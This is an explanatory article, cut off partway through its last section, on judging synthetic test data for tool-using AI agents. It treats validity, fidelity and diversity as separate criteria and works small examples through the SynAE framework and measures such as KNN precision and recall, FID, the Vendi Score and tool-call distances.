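# Validity, fidelity and diversity as separate criteria for synthetic evaluation data

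## What synthetic evaluation data is and the three questions asked of it

Synthetic evaluation data are test items that a language model or a program writes and developers use to measure an AI system rather than to train it. More and more of these systems are agents, which are language models that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a flight search. A test item for an agent is usually a trajectory, a complete record of one task that includes the user's instructions, the assistant's replies, the tool calls and the final output. The developer gives the agent the instructions and compares its actions with the ones in the record.

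A synthetic test set can have several unrelated faults. Its reference answers may be wrong, its tasks may look nothing like what customers ask for, or the same task may appear two hundred times. Researchers discuss these faults as problems of validity, fidelity and diversity, respectively. A developer choosing between two synthetic sets would rather compare one number than three, but whether one number is enough depends partly on what the three terms mean.

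### Why developers write their own tests

Many teams either aren't allowed to test with real records or don't have them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. In the survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Of the interviewed teams, 75% had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between live versions. The other five had built one, four from existing test cases, logs and support tickets, and one from scratch with expert labels. Teams in regulated fields described spending months collecting and labelling data. The researchers began recruiting interviewees through their own professional network, so the percentages are a rough guide, but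 the shortage of usable test data is hard to doubt.

The problem is worse before release, because a product without customers has no logs. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for scoring synthetic agent tests against real ones, lists sparse data before deployment and privacy among the reasons for using synthetic data.

Synthetic data can also cover rare cases that are missing from logs, which contain only what customers have already done. Microsoft's *Design synthetic test datasets for multi-agent evaluation*, a training unit for developers, uses a fictional chocolate shop as its example. It combines 20 basic scenarios with five levels of complexity, two kinds of customer and two adversarial conditions to produce 400 test cases. One awkward request is for "cheap luxury chocolates". Other benchmarks generate the conversation during the test. In *T1-Bench*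 (2026), a model plays a customer with a predefined goal, and the agent under test must call tools to serve that customer.

Models also write training data, but errors do a different kind of damage there. A few bad examples among thousands may do little harm because the sound ones outweigh them. In a test, each item measures the agent separately, so a wrong answer key makes that measurement wrong. If 10 of 100 items have a wrong key, an agent that does everything right scores 90, while one that shares the key's mistakes scores 100. A developer who chooses by score then ships the worse agent.

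The contrast is one of degree. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple correctness checks on synthetic examples mattered as much for a model's later performance as a larger dataset. A correct answer key can also become outdated. In Microsoft's example, a test item that expects a 30-day return window starts failing good agents once the shop changes its window to 45 days.

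### One trajectory and three ways to spoil it

*T1* (Chakraborty, Dashore and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 13,500 dialogues between a customer and a travel assistant, which has 14 tools for jobs like searching, filtering and saving results. In one illustration, the assistant has already looked up flights from New York to Boston and saved the results. The customer now asks to see only flights under $500. The correct tool calls fetch the saved results and filter them with a budget of 500. Adding an output, the list of remaining flights, completes the trajectory.

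If only the budget in the reference call changes, to 5,000, the customer's request reads as before and the set is just as varied. The item fails on validity alone, because the reference call no longer does what the customer asked and an agent that filters at $500 loses the point. According to Wang and colleagues, such items usually come from tool names or arguments that the generating model made up, or from outputs that look plausible without satisfying the instruction.

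The item fails on fidelity instead if the budget is corrected and the customer is rewritten to give both cities, the date, the cabin class and the $500 limit in a single opening message. The reference calls are right, and the item differs from its neighbours. But the flight dialogues in T1 average 8.2 turns, and much of the assistant's work in them is noticing which details the customer has left out and asking for them. A set full of customers who give every detail at once doesn't test that work, so it probably overstates the agent's ability.

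Unlike validity and fidelity, diversity can only be judged across a set of items, where an item may be redundant given the others. Suppose nine in ten real customers want to travel from New York to Boston for under $500, and a synthetic set of 1,000 items reproduces that proportion. Every item is valid and the set closely resembles the real data, but 900 of the items amount to the same test, which leaves only 100 for every other request a traveller might make.

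An item is valid if its reference tool calls or output accomplish the task it states. A synthetic set has fidelity to the extent that it resembles the real set in content, structure (how many turns, which tools in which order) or the results agents get on it. A set is diverse to the extent that its items differ from one another. In the online guide to *SynAE*, this question is "How varied are the synthetic samples from one another?" Fidelity is the only one of the three that requires the real data.

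"Real" data here means the set used as the reference. Wang and colleagues use 225 attraction-recommendation conversations from T1 as real data. A language model drafted the templates for these, Chakraborty and colleagues had human annotators revise them, and a script filled in the cities and names. The hotels and flights in T1 are also made up. High fidelity to T1 therefore shows that a synthetic set resembles T1, but not how closely it resembles what actual travellers say.

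### Rival meanings of "valid" and "diverse"

Validity in the sense above is a modest property, which Wang and colleagues call "a basic self-consistency check". A judge, by default a language model, reads the conversation and the reference calls and decides whether the calls accomplish the task. The check uses nothing outside the item.

Psychologists and test designers use "validity" in a much broader sense. Construct validity concerns whether a high score on a test supports the claim that the system has the ability in question. Suppose an agent scores 98% on 1,000 flight requests, all with correct keys and each solvable with a single filter call. A developer who concludes that the agent is good at planning trips has made a mistake, because the items don't involve planning, and no check of individual items could catch it. Unrealistic or repetitive items can undermine the same conclusion, so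 construct validity depends on fidelity, diversity and the choice of task as well as on correct keys. Calling a benchmark "valid" in this sense is therefore a much stronger claim than reporting that 98% of its items pass a judge.

The validity check varies with the kind of data, even for single items. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, mathematics and code are valid if they pass a verifier, a proof check or a set of tests, while the measures for agent data include whether a plan executes. The $5,000 filter would execute without error. Chakraborty and colleagues ran every block of T1's reference code, which caught syntax errors and misused placeholders, but they relied on the human reviewer to catch code that ran with the wrong budget.

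"Diversity" is more confusing, because the same literature uses it in two senses. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, measure how varied a set is in itself, as an effective number of distinct items. They contrast this with an older practice that defines diversity as coverage of a reference set. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) follow that practice in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, where they define diversity as whether the generated samples cover the full variability of the real ones.

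A dataset's variety and its coverage of the real data don't always go together. The monotonous Boston set covers its real data very well, since the real data are monotonous too. A set of requests for sixty kinds of trip that no customer ever takes is varied but covers none of the real data. In practice, Friedman and Dieng found image generators that produced every category in a labelled dataset but were still less diverse than the dataset, presumably because the pictures within each category were more alike.

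Papers use different names for the same kind of measurement. Nearest-neighbour recall is the share of real items that have a synthetic item close by. Naeem and colleagues discuss it as a measure of diversity, while SynAE classes it as fidelity and uses "diversity" only for variation within the synthetic set. Anyone who compares the "diversity" columns of two papers without checking the definitions is quite likely to be comparing different things. Calling the relation to real data "coverage" avoids this confusion.

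Variation within a set also has several components. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework from outside computer science to divide it into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items spread over them) and disparity (how unlike the categories are). For the travel assistant, requests covering forty destinations have more variety than requests covering ten, but they are poorly balanced if nine-tenths are for Boston. A museum, a ball game and a cooking class have more disparity than three museums. The paper also collects 21 diversity measures that work on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together, and finds their names unreliable. For example, "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. The two can rank a pair of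 datasets in opposite orders, because adding more items of the same sort generally increases the sum but not necessarily the mean.

### Standing in for real data, or adding to it

How much each property matters depends on what the synthetic set is for. Wang and colleagues consider fidelity especially important when the set replaces records that the developer is not allowed to use, usually for privacy reasons. They stress diversity when the set augments records that the developer does have, for example because those records came from a controlled setting and contain few outliers.

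A hypothetical example shows why the two uses need different test sets. Suppose 90% of customers make routine requests, which the agent handles correctly 95% of the time, and 10% make odd ones, which it handles correctly half the time. Its success rate in service is then 90.5%, but a test set split evenly between routine and odd requests would give 72.5%. The even split is therefore a bad replacement for real data, because it gives the wrong forecast of performance in service. It is much better for finding weaknesses, because it contains five times as many odd requests, on which the agent fails most often. Microsoft's grid of 400 cases is designed for this second use, so awkward requests get their own cells however rarely customers make them.

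The meaning of a low fidelity score therefore depends on how the synthetic data will be used. If the data will replace existing items, a low score is a defect. If it will augment them, a low score may mean that the new items differ in the way the developer wanted or that they are nonsense, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Any fixed weighting of fidelity against diversity will suit one use better than the other, although a developer who has settled on a use could choose weights to match, which is a fair argument for a single score. Validity should not be traded off against either criterion, because a wrong answer key is useless for both uses.

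When synthetic data is meant to replace private conversations, the most faithful substitute is a verbatim copy, which would score perfectly on resemblance but defeat the purpose of replacing them. Researchers working on image generators and medical records encountered this problem before agent testing existed.

### From a single distance to SynAE

For some years, the standard measure of image generators was a single number, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it for generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading kind of image generator. FID passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network, summarises each collection by the mean and covariance of the network's features, and computes the distance between the two summaries, with a smaller distance being better.

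Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) raised the objection a year later in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*. They trained two generators on handwritten digits and got nearly equal FIDs, 32 and 29. One generator drew convincing digits but only some of the ten, while the other appeared to cover all ten but drew them badly. A researcher trying to repair either generator would need to know which fault it had, and the FID did not show this. Sajjadi and colleagues replaced the single distance with precision, roughly how much of the generated data is realistic, and recall, how much of the real data the generator covers. They concluded that "a single-value summary is not adequate to compare generative models".

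Their own measures were soon revised. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, tried them on four versions of a face generator. The version that produced high-quality but very similar faces should have had the best precision, but it had the worst. Their replacement measures precision by checking whether each generated image falls within the neighbourhood of some real image, and recall by checking whether each real image falls within the neighbourhood of some generated one. Naeem and colleagues then pointed out that a real image far from all the others gets an enormous neighbourhood under this rule, so a generator can score well on precision by producing many images around it. They proposed further replacements, named density and coverage. *Position* (2025) reports that all the fidelity and diversity metrics it examined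 fail many simple sanity checks. Still, the disagreement from 2019 onwards was over how to measure the two properties, and the replacements continued to measure them separately.

In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) evaluate generalization as well as fidelity and diversity (in the coverage sense). Generalization means that the generated samples are not copies of the training data. Neither precision nor recall measures this, so they add an authenticity score. In their experiments, some well-known generators did well on fidelity and diversity because they had memorised real samples. Generalization may be the property that matters most to anyone replacing confidential records. It is a little surprising that SynAE includes no measure of copying, because it cites privacy as a main motive for synthetic tests and a verbatim copy of the real conversations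 would get full marks for fidelity.

This line of work had no criterion for validity in the sense of a correct answer key, because a generated face comes with no task or reference answer. Once the face looks real, little else about it can be wrong. A test item has a key, which can be wrong even when the item is realistic, as the $5,000 filter shows.

The move to agent tests did not immediately make validity prominent. *ESDAE*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a framework for evaluating synthetic trajectories, and its abstract mentions only fidelity and diversity. SynAE succeeded it in May 2026. The two abstracts share much of their wording, the same four groups of measures (instructions and responses, tool calls, outputs, and downstream evaluation) and the conclusion that no single metric is enough. But the ESDAE abstract is about how well synthetic tests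 "replicate" real data, while the SynAE abstract uses "replicate and augment" and lists validity first among the properties. These two changes are related, because resemblance to real data gives some indirect assurance that the keys are sound when a developer only imitates existing records, but much less for tasks that the real data never contained. Wang and colleagues justify the validity check by arguing that synthetic data "can appear faithful yet be unusable".

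The number of criteria is not settled. Zhang and colleagues, working independently, list four dimensions of quality, which are validity, fidelity, diversity and utility, meaning how well the data serve a later task. SynAE has no separate utility criterion. Its downstream comparison tests whether agents succeed as often and rank in the same order on synthetic tasks as on real ones, and it treats this as another kind of fidelity. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also includes privacy and benchmark contamination, but lists them separately under trustworthiness.

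## How validity, fidelity and diversity are measured

SynAE takes a real dataset, a synthetic dataset and, optionally, a few agents to run on both. For T1, the travel dialogues, Wang and colleagues list nineteen measures: two of validity, thirteen of fidelity and four of diversity. Some run from 0 to 1, others have no upper limit, and a few have names that mislead about whether higher or lower is better. Each measure misses some faults, and the easiest way to find out which ones is to work through small examples by hand.

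### Validity: a yes or no for each item

SynAE's judge checks the reference tool calls of each trajectory with one prompt and the final output with another, so the 225 conversations in T1 require 450 judgments. The judge must answer yes or no without explanation, and partial correctness counts as no. The Validity Rate is the share of yes answers. For example, if the judge answers yes for 216 of the 225 tool-call sequences, the rate for tool calls is 0.96.

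The judge's T1 prompt for tool calls contains the conversation, the calls and the rules for answering, but no list of the tools that exist, so the judge has no way to check whether a plausible tool name is real or made up. The prompt for outputs doesn't include the database records, so a recommendation for a museum that isn't in the database can pass. Neither prompt shows the calls and the output together, so an output that the item's own tool calls could never have produced can also pass.

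A developer can replace the judge with rules. One rule might extract the price limit from the request and compare it with the budget in the reference call, which would catch the $5,000 filter every time. Another might look up each tool name in the catalogue. These rules take little compute and avoid a language model's lapses, but somebody has to write them for each kind of task, and they catch only the faults the writer thought of.

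Some researchers check validity and realism together. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, count an example as correct only if it is both valid and realistic. This is reasonable for filtering out bad items, but a developer who sees a low rate of correct examples can't tell whether to repair the answer keys or rewrite the requests.

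### Nearest neighbours on a sheet of paper

KNN-Precision and KNN-Recall compare the content of the two datasets. SynAE takes them from *Struct-Bench* (Wang, Reis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier framework for private synthetic text, which took them from image generation. Both measures treat each request's embedding as a point.

KNN-Precision uses a circle around every real point, with a radius equal to the distance to that point's k-th nearest real neighbour. It is the share of synthetic points that fall inside at least one circle. KNN-Recall uses circles around the synthetic points instead, each reaching to the k-th nearest synthetic neighbour, and is the share of real points that fall inside at least one of them. A point on the edge of a circle counts as inside.

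Suppose there are four real requests. Two are about museums, at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and two are about ball games, at (4, 0) and (4, 1). Let k be 1. Each real point's nearest real neighbour is at distance 1, so the circles around all four real points have radius 1.

A synthetic set of four copies of the museum request at (0, 0) has a KNN-Precision of 4/4 = 1, because all four copies lie inside a real circle. Each copy's nearest synthetic neighbour is another copy at distance 0, so the synthetic circles shrink to a single point. That point contains one of the four real requests, so KNN-Recall is 1/4. Both scores are accurate, since everything in the set is realistic but most of the real data is missing. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with 200 copies of one conversation from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Precision was 1.000 and recall was 0.005, or one in 200.

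If one of the four copies is replaced with a garbled request at (10, 1) that resembles nothing a customer has asked, precision falls to 3/4, as it should, because the new point lies 6 units from the nearest real point. But its nearest synthetic neighbour is √101 (about 10.05) units away, so its circle is large enough to contain all four real points. Recall therefore rises from 1/4 to 1, even though the set still has nothing about ball games. *Rarity Score* (2022) describes this fault in image evaluation, where a sparsely located synthetic sample exaggerates the synthetic region and can inflate recall. A developer who averaged precision and recall would choose the set with the garbled request, which scores 0.875, over the four copies, which score 0.625.

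Naeem and colleagues' coverage measure avoids this by keeping the circles around the real points and counting how many contain a synthetic point. In the example, coverage is two out of four with or without the stray point. SynAE uses the older recall measure.

Perfect precision and recall guarantee rather little, because a synthetic set of only two items can achieve both. Suppose the two items are requests copied from the real points at (0, 0) and (4, 1). They are √17, or about 4.12, units apart, so the circle around each is large enough to contain every real point, and precision and recall are both 1. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the general method, which is to pick the two real points farthest apart.

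A generator can also get proportions wrong without lowering either score. Alaa and colleagues point out that a generator has perfect precision and recall if its samples occupy the same region as the real ones, even if they are distributed quite differently within it. For example, both scores can be perfect when nine in ten real customers want Boston but only one in ten synthetic customers does.

The scores also depend on k and on the number of items. A larger k makes the circles bigger, which raises both scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. The datasets in SynAE have only 200 to 260 items, so a single outlier probably changes the scores much more. Two KNN scores are comparable only if they come from the same embedding, the same k and sets of about the same size.

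### The Fréchet distance on small samples

SynAE also reports FID, computed on text embeddings instead of image features. If the real embeddings have mean m and covariance matrix C, and the synthetic ones have mean m′ and covariance matrix C′, then

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + tr(C + C′ − 2(C^½ C′ C^½)^½).

The first term measures how far the centre of the data has moved, and the second measures how much its spread and correlations have changed. In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

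Because FID compares only means and covariances, two very different sets can get a perfect score. Suppose eight real requests lie on a line, four at −1 (museums) and four at +1 (ball games). Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. The synthetic set has one request at −2, six at 0 and one at +2. Its mean is also 0, and its variance is (4 + 4)/8 = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. FID is exactly 0, a perfect score, although the two sets have no points in common and most of the synthetic requests lie in the gap between the two real groups. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) makes the general point for text that this distance does not detect differences that leave the mean and covariance roughly unchanged.

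The same trick works in real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. *What FID Hides* (2026) started from random noise and adjusted a batch of images until their features had the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a batch of real photographs.

Real photographs compared with real photographs ought to score close to 0. They scored 58.6 because the batches had only 512 images, and FID is biased upwards on small samples. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated X-rays and other radiology images, reports that FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 when the sample grew twentyfold, with the same generator and the same real data. Agent tests also have small samples. The sentence embeddings that Su and colleagues mainly use have 384 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has 73,920 distinct entries, and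 T1 would supply only 225 conversations to estimate them.

A developer can reduce the problem by comparing only sets of equal size against the same real data. At a fixed size, *M3-Score* found that FID varied less between repeated draws than its own proposed measure. But equal sizes don't always produce the right ranking. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites a constructed example in 2,048 dimensions where FID consistently ranks two distributions in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples.

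FID can also fail to detect missing items when the real data vary little. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that a generator missed much of the variation in photographs of lemons and broccoli but still had a good FID for both.

### The structure of conversations and tool calls

Content measures can miss a broken format. *Struct-Bench* describes a dataset in which every turn must begin with a speaker label. A synthetic sample with a friendly question and a sensible reply, but no labels, scores high on precision and is useless to any program that needs the labels. SynAE therefore adds measures of structure. Nearly all of them compute some property of every item, then measure the distance between that property's distributions in the real and synthetic sets.

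SynAE compares numerical data using the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two lists of equal length, this is the root mean square difference between their values after both lists are sorted and paired in order. For categories, SynAE uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share of the real data and its share of the synthetic data. If half the real requests are for Boston and half for Austin, while the synthetic set has 80% and 20%, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. For either measure, a distance of 0 means the distributions are identical.

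**Key Node Dependency** applies the recipe to the fit between neighbouring turns. SynAE embeds each instruction and its response and takes their cosine similarity (1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction), then does the same for each response and the instruction that follows. Suppose three real conversations have similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and three synthetic ones have 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Every pair differs by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. Synthetic similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would give the same result, because the distance doesn't show whether the synthetic replies are more or less relevant than the real ones. It doesn't measure topic either, so a set of conversations about car repairs would have a distance of 0 from T1 if its replies were as closely related to their requests as T1's are.

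**Attribute Match** compares listed properties one at a time, so it can miss differences in how they are combined. For T1, the properties are the number of instructions, the lengths of instructions and responses, the city and the type of attraction. If half of real customers ask for museums in Boston and half for beaches in Miami, a synthetic set split evenly between beaches in Boston and museums in Miami matches perfectly on both city and attraction type.

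The distances also differ in scale. Total variation can't exceed 1, but a Wasserstein distance has the same unit as the attribute. On ACP, a benchmark of planning questions, the attribute is instruction length in tokens, and Attribute Match ranges from about 3 to 115 in the results of Wang and colleagues. Attribute Match has to be rescaled before it can be averaged with the other measures, and the choice of scale determines its weight in the average.

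Two measures compare the reference tool calls. **Tool Usage Match** is the total variation distance between the distributions of calls across tools, and **Tool Call Number Match** is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of calls per trajectory. Despite the word "match", lower is better for both, as it is for Attribute Match.

The **k-step planning distance** measures differences in the order of calls, which neither of the previous two metrics depends on. For every sequence of k − 1 calls in the real data, SynAE computes the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions of the next tool. It then adds up these distances, giving more weight to sequences that are common in the real data. (The paper defines the weights as counts, but all its reported distances are below 1, so the weights are presumably shares.) Wang and colleagues use k = 2 and k = 3.

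Suppose the agent searches, filters, then saves in every real trajectory, but filters, searches, then saves in every synthetic one. Both sets use each tool equally often and have three calls per trajectory, so the two simpler measures are 0. With k = 2, after a search the agent always filters in the real set and always saves in the synthetic set, so the distance is 1. After a filter, it always saves in the real set and always searches in the synthetic set, so the distance is also 1. The weighted total is therefore 1, the worst possible value.

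The weights come only from the real data, so a sequence that occurs only in the synthetic set has zero weight, whatever follows it. All three measures also ignore the tools' inputs. A synthetic set that matched the real data except that every $500 filter had become a $5,000 filter would score a perfect 0 on each measure.

### Fidelity of results: do agents fare the same?

A developer may not care whether synthetic requests look real as long as the test gives the right results. SynAE checks the results by running several agents on both the real and synthetic sets. A judge decides whether each agent's tool calls or output are functionally equivalent to the reference, and these decisions are used to calculate each agent's success rate on each set.

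The difficulty gap, which SynAE calls Task Difficulty Difference, is the absolute difference between an agent's success rates on real and synthetic tasks, averaged over the agents. Ranking agreement is the Spearman correlation between the agents' rankings on the real and synthetic tasks. SynAE's name for it, "Ranking Divergence", is misleading because higher values mean closer agreement, and 1 means the rankings are the same.

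Wang and colleagues publish the success rates of three agents on T1 and on two synthetic versions of it. The same model wrote both versions, once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 0.5. (Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choices of words are.)

| Dataset | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real T1 | 100% | 63.6% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
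| Synthetic, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32.0% | 29.7% |

At the lower temperature, the three differences are 0, 7 and 32 percentage points, so the difficulty gap is their average, 13 points, or 0.13. At the higher temperature, they are 0, 32 and 66 points, so the gap is about 0.33.

On the real data, the agents rank in the order Agent 1, Agent 3, Agent 2. The set made at temperature 0.1 keeps that order, so its ranking agreement is 1. The set made at 0.5 swaps Agents 2 and 3. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in an agent's rank and n is the number of agents. Two agents move one place each, so the ranking agreement is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

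The difficulty gap is the more informative of the two measures. At temperature 0.1, agreement is 1 even though Agent 3 lost almost a third of its score. At temperature 0.5, agreement drops to 0.5 because of a 2.3-point difference between Agents 2 and 3. A slightly better run by Agent 3 would have brought agreement back to 1 while barely changing the gap. Three agents are also very few for a correlation. They can finish in six orders, three of which have an agreement of 0.5 or more with the true one, so a test that ranked the agents at random would reach at least 0.5 half the time.

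Equal success rates don't show that the two sets test the same abilities. An agent might fail only the 40 museum requests in a real set of 100 and only the 40 sports requests in a synthetic set of 100. The difficulty gap would be 0, but a developer who used the synthetic set to decide what to fix would work on sports requests instead of museum requests. Wrong answer keys can also widen or narrow the gap, since success means agreement with the key. If a synthetic set is too easy but a tenth of its keys are wrong, the wrong keys may lower the success rate enough to hide part of the gap.

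The procedure also leaves out some of what makes real conversations hard. At every turn the agent receives the recorded conversation so far, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. The agents in the experiments were small, with language models of one to eight billion parameters, so a gap measured on them may not carry over to the much stronger agent the developer wants to test.

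### Diversity as an effective number of items

The Vendi Score of Friedman and Dieng measures diversity using only the synthetic set and a rule for how similar two items are. For n items, the similarities form an n × n matrix K, with 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common. The eigenvalues λ of K/n are non-negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of the different kinds of item in the set. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. It ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

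Take four requests that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs. The matrix is

| | A | A | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After division by 4, its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, and exp(ln 2) = 2. The four items therefore count as two, as a person would judge by looking at them.

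Averaging the dissimilarities is simpler, but the average levels off quickly. For two, four and eight equally common kinds of item, it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi Score gives 2, 4 and 8. The average can also be high when the data contains duplicates. Friedman and Dieng compared several generators of molecules, and one ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi Score. It had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and the clusters differed a lot from one another.

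The Vendi Score falls sharply when some requests are much more common than others. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests ask for the same flight to Boston, and that the other 100 have nothing in common with that request or with each other. The set has 101 distinct requests. Its eigenvalues are one of 0.9 and a hundred of 0.001, so the entropy is 0.79 and the score is 2.2.

Partial similarity matters even more in practice. Two requests with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and count as 1.38 items. If 225 different requests have a similarity of 0.7 between any two, which is plausible for texts that are all about sightseeing, one eigenvalue is about 0.70, the others share the remaining 0.30, and the score is 9.3. The real T1 conversations score 9.8. This mostly reflects how close together the embedding model places texts on the same subject, and doesn't mean that T1 has only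 ten different conversations. Vendi Scores from different embedding models are therefore not comparable. The embedding must also capture the right kind of difference. Su and colleagues found that diversity measures couldn't detect variety of meaning when they used an embedding built to capture style.

Nonsense raises the Vendi Score, as Friedman and Dieng warn. The four copies of the museum request have a score of 1. Replacing one of them with the garbled stray, and treating the stray as wholly dissimilar to the other three, gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. The same bad item therefore improves both recall and diversity. Of the measures worked through on this example, only precision gets worse.

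### Diversity of tool calls and arguments

SynAE computes the similarity between two sequences of tool calls from their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. A flight search followed by a hotel search differs from a flight search alone by one deletion, so the similarity is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

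This rule is technically flawed because the Vendi Score requires a positive semidefinite similarity, one that never produces negative eigenvalues, and similarity based on edit distance doesn't guarantee that. For example, if F is a flight search and H is a hotel search, the five sequences HF, FH, H, FF and HFH give a matrix with one negative eigenvalue, whose logarithm is undefined. A program can set such values to zero, and the effect may well be small, but the result is not strictly a Vendi Score.

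For agents with few tools, a bigger limitation is that SynAE seems to compare the names of tools and not their arguments. This would explain why the real T1 conversations have a Vendi Score of only 2.9 for tool calls, although they involve many cities. Greenstein and colleagues say that arguments deserve their own measure. In their example, a model asked to write test requests for a stock-market tool will mostly ask about a few famous companies, such as Apple, unless it is deliberately made to vary them. An agent that has memorized Apple's ticker symbol can then pass even if it can't find an obscure one. A calendar or travel assistant has a small, fixed set of tools, so most of the variety in its tests has to come from the arguments and the wording. Greenstein and colleagues therefore measure these two separately. For arguments, they group similar values into clusters and compute the entropy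 of the clusters.

### Diversity by labelled categories

**Attribute Diversity** in SynAE is also an entropy, but over categories the developer chooses. A person or a model assigns each item to one category, such as museums in Austin, and the entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each category's share of the items. With four equally common categories, every p is ¼ and the entropy is −4 × ¼ ln ¼ = ln 4, or about 1.39. If one category grows to 70% and the other three have 10% each, the entropy drops to 0.94.

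The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which is 4 in the even case and 2.6 in the uneven one. For the real T1 data, Attribute Diversity over pairs of city and attraction type is 4.26, and exp(4.26) is about 71. The same 225 conversations therefore count as about 71 kinds of request by their labels and 10 by their embeddings. Both numbers are valid, so a developer who reports the diversity of T1 has to say which one they mean.

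Attribute Diversity is easier to interpret than the Vendi Score, but it depends entirely on the labels. A set with 250 identical copies of one item in each of four categories would still score ln 4, the maximum for four categories. A museum and an art gallery count as no more alike than a museum and a ball game. A set reaches the maximum only when all categories are equally common, so if real customers overwhelmingly want Boston, a set that matches their requests will score badly.

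### The measures side by side

In the table below, "domain knowledge" means dataset-specific facts that a developer has to supply, such as which attributes matter. The result-based measures also require running agents, and every measure based on embeddings requires choosing an embedding model.

| Measure | Criterion | Better when | Real data needed? | Domain knowledge needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
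| Validity Rate | Validity | Higher | No | Not with an LLM judge; yes for rule-based checks |
| KNN-Precision | Fidelity (content) | Higher | Yes | No |
| KNN-Recall | Fidelity (content; coverage) | Higher | Yes | No |
| FID | Fidelity (content) | Lower | Yes | No |
| Key Node Dependency | Fidelity (structure) | Lower | Yes | A little: which turns to pair |
| Attribute Match | Fidelity (structure and content) | Lower | Yes | Yes for attributes such as city; no for lengths and counts |
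| Tool Usage Match | Fidelity (structure) | Lower | Yes | No |
| Tool Call Number Match | Fidelity (structure) | Lower | Yes | No |
| k-step planning distance | Fidelity (structure) | Lower | Yes | No |
| Difficulty gap (Task Difficulty Difference) | Fidelity (results) | Lower | Yes | No |
| Ranking agreement ("Ranking Divergence") | Fidelity (results) | Higher | Yes | No |
| Vendi Score | Diversity | Higher | No | No |
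| Attribute Diversity | Diversity | Higher | No | Yes: the categories |

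## What mathematics says about a single score

A developer who has computed nineteen measures will want to combine them into one, but any such summary loses information. For one measure of resemblance, a few lines of algebra show exactly what information it loses.

### Splitting a distance in two

The measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or transport cost. Imagine each dataset as piles of sand, one at each item's position in embedding space. The distance is the least work, counted as weight times distance moved, that turns the synthetic piles into the real ones. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, split it into two parts. (They are a different group from the one behind SynAE.)

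Let the synthetic items lie at points xᵢ with weights aᵢ, and the real items at points yⱼ with weights bⱼ. Each set of weights sums to 1. A transport plan moves an amount γᵢⱼ from each xᵢ to each yⱼ, using up every aᵢ and delivering exactly bⱼ to each yⱼ. The distance W is the smallest value of Σ γᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all such plans.

Without the delivery condition, a real point can receive any amount. The plan with the smallest total weighted distance then sends each synthetic item to its nearest real neighbour, giving a total of N = Σ aᵢ minⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ). A plan that meets both conditions can't have a total below N, because it moves each item's weight at least as far as the nearest real point, so the remainder R = W − N is never negative. N reflects fidelity, because it measures how far the synthetic items lie from anything real. R is the extra distance needed to supply the real points that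 the nearest-neighbour rule left short. Wang, Manole and colleagues call this part diversity, though "coverage" describes it better.

To turn these costs into scores between 0 and 1, they divide by κ, the average distance between two randomly drawn real items, and take exponentials:

F = exp(−N/κ), D = exp(−R/κ), F × D = exp(−(N + R)/κ) = exp(−W/κ).

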